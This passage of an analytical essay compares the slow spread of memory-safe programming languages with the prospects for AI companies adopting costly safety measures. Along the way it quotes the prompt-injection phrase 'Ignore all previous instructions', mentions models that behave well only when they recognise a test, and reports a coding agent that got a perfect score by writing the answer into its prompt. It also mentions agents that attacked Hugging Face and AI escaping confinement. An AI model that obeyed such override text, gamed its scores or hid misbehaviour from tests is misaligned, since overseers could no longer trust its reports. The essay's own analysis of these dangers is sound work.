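OpenAI's response suggests that the laws have so far mostly led companies to describe what they already do. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how its existing practices meet California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI still bases its decisions on its older Preparedness Framework and says that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

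Amodei's proposed waiting period would be a different kind of rule, because it names a specific measure and would delay every leading company by the same amount. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period he wants the law to require.

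## Does the comparison with AI hold?

Writers on AI safety have borrowed from computer security since at least 2017, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. It is an invented conversation in which a security specialist explains to a philanthropist why secure software needs separate attention. A sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, deals with entirely new kinds of system that have no established best practices. Both are about how to design something safe, and fewer people have asked whether companies will pay for it.

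### Who has compared the two fields

The LessWrong post *Security Mindset* (2022) is by elspood, who had attacked and defended computer systems for a living for over 20 years. It describes a client whose website had the same flaw every year, because its programmers kept blocking the latest attack instead of fixing the cause.

On adoption, elspood found that the best predictor of an organisation's security defects was how strongly its leaders supported security, mainly through incentives. One employer threatened to dismiss any developer who closed a report of a security flaw without fixing the flaw. Most companies had weaker incentives. The retailer TJX, for example, paid millions of dollars in fines after one of the largest data breaches in history, but its share price soon recovered.

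In the discussion accompanying the post's section *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, one reader saw Rust as one answer to the problem that "nobody cares about security enough to do it right". Rust's restrictions put some developers off, but many of those who stayed found them helpful. The reader wasn't sure what the equivalent for AI would be, and suggested tools that identify a safe subset of AI systems while keeping most of the economic benefit. elspood was more doubtful about the whole comparison, and called alignment "an oblique or orthogonal problem in many ways".

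In another LessWrong discussion, two commenters disagreed about what "not writing in C" would mean for AI. One equated it with not building AGI at all, thought nobody was seriously considering that, and hoped that several layers of imperfect protection would be enough. The other said it would mean giving up machine learning, the method behind all of today's leading models, and argued that current safety methods resemble the protections that compilers add to C, which help but can't withstand a determined search for gaps. This is mainly a technical point, but if it is right, switching would mean giving up most of what AI companies have built.

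*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le et al., 2025) is almost entirely about technique. It compares memory attacks with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in the text that a model reads. A language model receives its developer's instructions and the user's text as one string, just as a computer keeps code and data in the same memory. For 22 months, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override the developer's instructions in OpenAI's leading models. The paper concludes that defenders can't win this sort of contest by patching and need a different environment, like the one safe languages provide for memory.

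They also liken safety training to the security added to the internet's routing system, since neither original design included protection. They say that redesigning the routing system would be very expensive, but don't discuss who would pay to redesign AI.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), which is also about technique, recommends memory-safe languages for the software around an AI agent but notes that they don't prevent prompt injection. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) predicts that prompt injection will be largely mitigated but not eliminated, as it considers buffer overflows to be. This prediction is less reassuring than it sounds, because memory errors, which include buffer overflows, still made up about 70% of the flaws Microsoft was fixing in 2019.

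### The argument about adoption

None of these works sets out the argument about adoption in full. It would go roughly like this:

1. A method that makes advanced AI safe may cost developers more than an unsafe one.
2. Memory-safe languages also cost more, and spread widely in low-level software only once their cost was small.
3. AI developers will respond to cost in much the same way as software makers did.
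4. Dangerous AI may arrive before a costly method could spread at that pace.
5. Therefore a costly method will spread too late, unless its cost falls or rules compel developers to use it.

AI developers accept that making systems safer may have drawbacks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an AI agent that explains its reasoning in a form people can read, but works more slowly as a result. The paper recommends making safe designs perform better, as Rust's developers did for memory safety. Developers have so far reported effects ranging from a net benefit, for InstructGPT, to about 24% more computing, for the first version of Anthropic's classifiers.

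The argument assumes that somebody will find a method that works. Hoare's compiler checked array bounds in 1963, long before anyone could make all low-level code safe with little overhead. Alignment researchers don't yet have a remedy as dependable as a bounds check, even an expensive one. The claim about timing also depends on forecasts of AI progress, which can't be checked against the history of programming languages.

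Memory safety also offers little evidence that rules would help. The US government never required the whole industry to switch, and its defence department dropped its own requirement to use Ada. Ronacher warns that forcing people to adopt a technology before they are ready provokes a backlash.

Seat belts are a better example of governments successfully compelling a safety measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recounts that Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and that 65% of Americans still opposed mandatory seat belt laws in 1984. US rules had required car makers to fit belts since 1968. The report cites an official estimate that belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. It also notes that a seat belt doesn't interfere with a car's main job and adds little to the car's price. So seat belts are evidence that governments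 can compel a cheap measure, but much weaker evidence that they can compel one that makes the product worse.

The claim that AI developers will behave like software makers is the most open to dispute, because the two industries differ in at least six ways.

### AI companies replace their models quickly

Programs written in C in the 1990s are still running, but AI models are replaced much sooner. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 four months later. Suppose every four months, half of the people still using a company's older models move to newer ones. After a year, an eighth would still be using the older models. In the model of Android's flaws, by contrast, 78% of the old flaws would remain after a year. An AI company that applied a new safety method to every new model could therefore protect most of its users within months.

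However, customers don't always replace a model when its maker does. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants became widespread among programmers within one to four years of release, but healthcare AI systems that match human accuracy in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. A hospital that has completed this process has good reason to keep its model.

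Models that anyone can download are even harder to replace, because the developer can't withdraw the copies. In *Building Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) write that there appears to be no established process for deciding who looks after such models over their lifetime.

The installed base also includes the methods, computers and skills that companies use to make models. Adding a classifier leaves nearly all of these unchanged. A replacement for machine learning would make many of them useless, and even a different way of pretraining could require years of new experiments. Short model lifetimes therefore help most with measures that developers can add to their current methods, and least with the fundamental redesign that Williams-King and colleagues want.

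### A few companies decide

Android changed faster than Linux, where around 1,800 maintainers decide which code to accept. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a few executives could change how most of the industry works. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning within weeks of deciding this was necessary.

But having few developers also makes each refusal more important. Google protected Android's users by switching to Rust, whatever other companies did, but some AI dangers might threaten everyone even if only one developer is careless. Suppose there are five leading developers, each with an 80% chance of adopting a safety method in time. If they decide independently, the chance that all five adopt it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If they move together because of a law or an agreement, that chance could be as high as 80%.

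In practice they would be somewhere in between, since the companies watch and copy one another. They also compete closely, which is why so many of their employees asked the US government to help control the pace. Concentration makes rapid adoption possible, but adopting a costly method probably still requires some coordination.

### Misalignment is harder to count

Counts of memory flaws helped Google decide to use Rust and choose where to begin. AI failures are harder to count. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming* explains that people can usually reproduce a security flaw, explain it and judge how serious it is. Testers who find a prompt that produces a harmful answer may not know why it worked or how often similar prompts would work. They may also disagree about whether the answer is harmful.

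Carlini (2024) warned alignment researchers about this problem in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He is a security researcher who had spent years testing defences for image-recognition programs. An attacker can change a photo of a cat so slightly that nobody notices, and the program becomes almost certain that the photo shows guacamole.

One defence, which researchers had published at a leading security conference, identified 92% of images correctly when not under attack. Their own attack should have lowered that score, but it raised it to nearly 100%. Carlini changed one character of the code so that the attack altered the images in the opposite direction, and the score fell to 5%. Researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on this problem over a decade and made little progress.

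Carlini could find out within two days whether a defence for images worked, but thought nobody could do the same for a language model. One reason is that the goal is hard to define. Nobody has a mathematical function that equals 1 when a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise.

Misalignment may also stay hidden. A buffer overflow exists whether or not anyone is testing the program, but a misaligned model could behave well only when it recognises a test. Williams-King and colleagues compare this with malicious software that does nothing while security researchers are watching it. A low failure count could therefore mean that a model is safe or that it is good at spotting tests.

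Training can make this worse. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes how the researcher Hadfield-Menell asked a coding agent to improve a prompt for a simple planning problem. The agent wrote the answer into the prompt and got a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell blames training that favors whatever a computer can score over goals that nobody knows how to score.

The best reply is that nobody could count every memory flaw either. Microsoft and Chromium counted only the flaws people had found, and the figures were still useful. AI developers already measure how many jailbreaks succeed and how many harmless requests their models refuse. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their written specifications, but that this improvement has not kept up with the higher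 stakes.

This reply works well for misuse, because testers can imitate the people who would attack a model. It works less well for a model that conceals its aims, because the evidence would come from the model under suspicion. If better measurement speeds adoption, companies will probably adopt protections against misuse sooner than those against hidden misalignment.

### Some of the harm could be permanent

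Attacks on software have done enormous damage, but people have recovered from them. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* mentions the NotPetya attack, which caused an estimated $10 billion or more in damage, and the Equifax breach, which exposed records on over 160 million people. Only NotPetya involved a memory error, which was in Windows. The Equifax thieves got in through a flaw in software written in Java.

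The software industry survived its mistakes, so it could learn from thousands of them. elspood recalls that programmers needed many examples of cross-site scripting before they understood the correct fix. Alignment researchers may not get more than one real example of the worst failures, because the first could be fatal.

The incentive problem that Anderson and Moore described remains even if the possible harm from AI is far greater. The risk of a disaster that could kill its own staff may give a company more reason to pay for prevention, but the company would still bear only a tiny part of a harm that falls on everyone, and its executives may not believe the danger is real.

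But AI companies may get milder warnings before any catastrophe. Sidhpurwala and colleagues observe that security is often years behind a new technology and that industries usually correct themselves only after a major incident. OpenAI introduced its expensive monitoring soon after its agents attacked Hugging Face, whereas OpenSSL's developers kept writing in C after Heartbleed. This suggests that AI companies can react faster than software makers did, at least when the incident is their own and they can add the remedy in weeks. Relying on this would be risky, because the first clear warning might not be mild.

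### Nobody can check that a model is aligned

Rust's compiler can check memory safety, the property developers adopt the language to get. *how safe is zig* explains that Rust programs combine a small number of basic rules. Unsafe code can add new rules, and the compiler verifies that the rest of the program uses them validly. If the unsafe parts are correct, programmers can combine thousands of safe pieces without rechecking the whole program.

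AI developers get no such assurance from most alignment methods. *Lessons From Red Teaming* cites a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing a certain output, some sufficiently long prompt will make it do so. Training on human ratings therefore makes harmful answers harder to obtain without ruling them out. A company can measure how much the training costs but has to estimate how much it improves safety.

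Even in ordinary software, making a whole class of mistakes impossible often requires programmers to give something up. elspood spent years looking for ways to do this, and found workable ones for only about 80% of the flaws in web applications. Buffer overflows disappeared from these applications because programmers no longer had direct control of memory. elspood doubted that AI researchers would accept similar limits.

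elspood's post also argues that full proofs of security are out of reach, because no program can correctly judge every other program. A reader objected that a checker doesn't have to. It can accept the programs it can prove secure and send the rest back for changes. Rust's compiler does much the same for memory safety when it rejects correct programs that it can't verify. elspood agreed that software could have proofs of many useful security properties.

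For AI, it is harder to say what the proof should show. Williams-King and colleagues describe proposals in which an AI system must prove that an action is harmless and a simple program checks the proof, so nobody would need to understand how the AI produced it. But they accept that harmlessness depends on things like human intentions, which are hard to express in mathematics.

*Escaping the Quicksand* (Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, 2026) describes an easier target, proving that an untrusted AI system can't escape the software that confines it. Such a proof would be valuable, but it wouldn't cover what the AI does with the access people choose to give it.

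Companies may not need a guarantee that a safety measure always works before they adopt it. They adopted stack canaries, which attackers could get round, because the canaries were easy to add and stopped some attacks. Some alignment researchers also think security is a misleading analogy for alignment. They argue that attackers look for the 1% of cases a security measure misses, while nothing in ordinary training is trying to defeat an alignment method, so a method that works 99% of the time might be close to a solution. This argument fails if training produces a model that itself looks for the cases the method misses.

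The lack of a guarantee may be a bigger problem for governments than for companies. A government could require companies to use a memory-safe language and check fairly easily whether they did. It can also require a company to monitor its AI models, but it has no reliable way to check whether the models are aligned.

### AI could do the work of switching

AI translated Bun into Rust in 11 days, so it might also make safety methods quicker to develop and install. But it would speed up a company's other research too. Suppose a safety measure used to delay a new model by six weeks, and AI reduces that to two. If rivals now make three times as much progress per week, the company falls just as far behind as before. AI lowers this part of the alignment tax only if it speeds up safety work more than other research.

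*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) rejects the plan to first build an AI that is expert in AI research and then have it solve alignment. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod are similarly sceptical about software. They expect AI to intensify the race between attackers and defenders, because cheaper programming leads to larger programs, in which more errors can go unnoticed. They also worry that engineers will lose the skills to fix problems that AI can't.

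Bun's developers could largely trust the translation because they had a compiler and thorough tests to check it. Alignment researchers have no comparable way to tell whether a model has good aims, so AI might produce safety research faster than people can check it.

AI should be more useful for cutting the cost of protections that already have clear measures of success. When Anthropic made its classifiers cheaper, it could check how many attacks they still blocked and how many harmless requests they refused. AI could probably speed up this kind of engineering a great deal, because the tests would catch bad changes.

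### One case, chosen after the fact

Someone who already believes that AI companies won't pay for safety could choose memory safety as an example because it was slow. Even without that bias, one case can't tell us much. Suppose we begin with no idea how often costly safety measures spread late, and treat every possible rate as equally likely. After seeing n cases, of which s were late, the chance that the next one will be late is

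(s + 1) / (n + 2)

One late case out of one raises the estimate only modestly, from 50% to 67%. Ten out of ten would raise it to 92%. Both figures assume that the cases were picked at random, and memory safety wasn't.

DFRLab thinks it unlikely that other areas of cybersecurity offer returns as strong as those of memory safety. If so, memory safety is an unusual case, and the comparison with AI could mislead in either direction. A measure with smaller benefits might spread even more slowly. But the move to safe languages was burdened by an unusually large amount of old code, and a measure without that burden could spread much faster.

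For years, most websites didn't encrypt their connections, partly because the owner had to buy a certificate and install it by hand. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, made certificates free and largely automatic at the end of 2015. Over the next four years, the share of pages that Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections roughly doubled, to about 80%. Browsers had also begun to warn people about unencrypted sites, so free, automatic certificates weren't the only cause of the increase.

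By contrast, formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and prove what a program does, struggled for decades to gain widespread use in industry, according to Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod. Cost was one reason, and they think organisations often decline to reduce a risk when doing so looks mainly like an expense. They also blame a cultural divide, because some researchers promoted proof as an alternative to the testing that engineers relied on. More recent projects have succeeded by working with existing systems. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) claims more generally that mature safety practices for new technologies have often taken many decades to develop.

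These are still examples that somebody remembered because they seemed relevant. For a fair test, researchers would have to choose the cases before looking at how adoption turned out. They could take every protection a professional body recommended in a certain decade, then keep those that worked, burdened the adopter and mainly benefited other people. The list would need to include protections that nobody adopted, and those that spread so quickly that nobody wrote about them.

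For each safety measure, researchers would record how many organisations had to agree, whether outsiders could check the result, whether there was a major incident, and whether the law required the measure. They would also need to know what the measure cost before it spread, because widespread use often makes a technology cheaper, and a low cost today may be a result of adoption rather than a cause of it. They could then compare how long each measure took to reach half of all new products.

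Adopting a safeguard also doesn't necessarily reduce harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies Ralph Nader's criticism of the car industry to AI, and argues that safety depends on the whole system in which people use a technology. It notes that drivers with seat belts may take more risks. An AI company might likewise use a cheap safeguard to justify releasing a more dangerous model, so a fair study would measure harm as well as adoption.

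### When to expect fast, slow or no adoption

If memory safety is a reasonable guide, its history suggests the following:

| Likely adoption | Conditions | Software example | Closest AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, within two or three years | The measure improves the product or costs very little, and works with existing systems | Rust in Firefox's style engine | InstructGPT's training; two-stage classifiers |
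| Slow, over many years | The measure has lasting benefits for the company but requires new skills and changes to existing systems | Rust in Linux | A new training method that performs about as well as the old one |
| Little or none without compulsion | The measure makes the product much worse or requires starting again, and mainly benefits other people | SoftBound with CETS | A replacement for machine learning that is safer but less capable |

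A company can move up a row if somebody else pays to develop the measure, as Mozilla did with Rust, or if early results persuade its managers. If nobody can tell whether a measure works, the company may never adopt it, even if it looks cheap.

OpenAI's monitoring doesn't fit neatly into the table, because the company adopted it quickly despite its high cost. The response of other leading developers will be a useful test of the comparison. If they accept a similar cost without an incident of their own or a law requiring it, memory safety will have been too pessimistic a guide. If they wait until monitoring costs a few percent, they will be behaving much as the makers of C and C++ software did.
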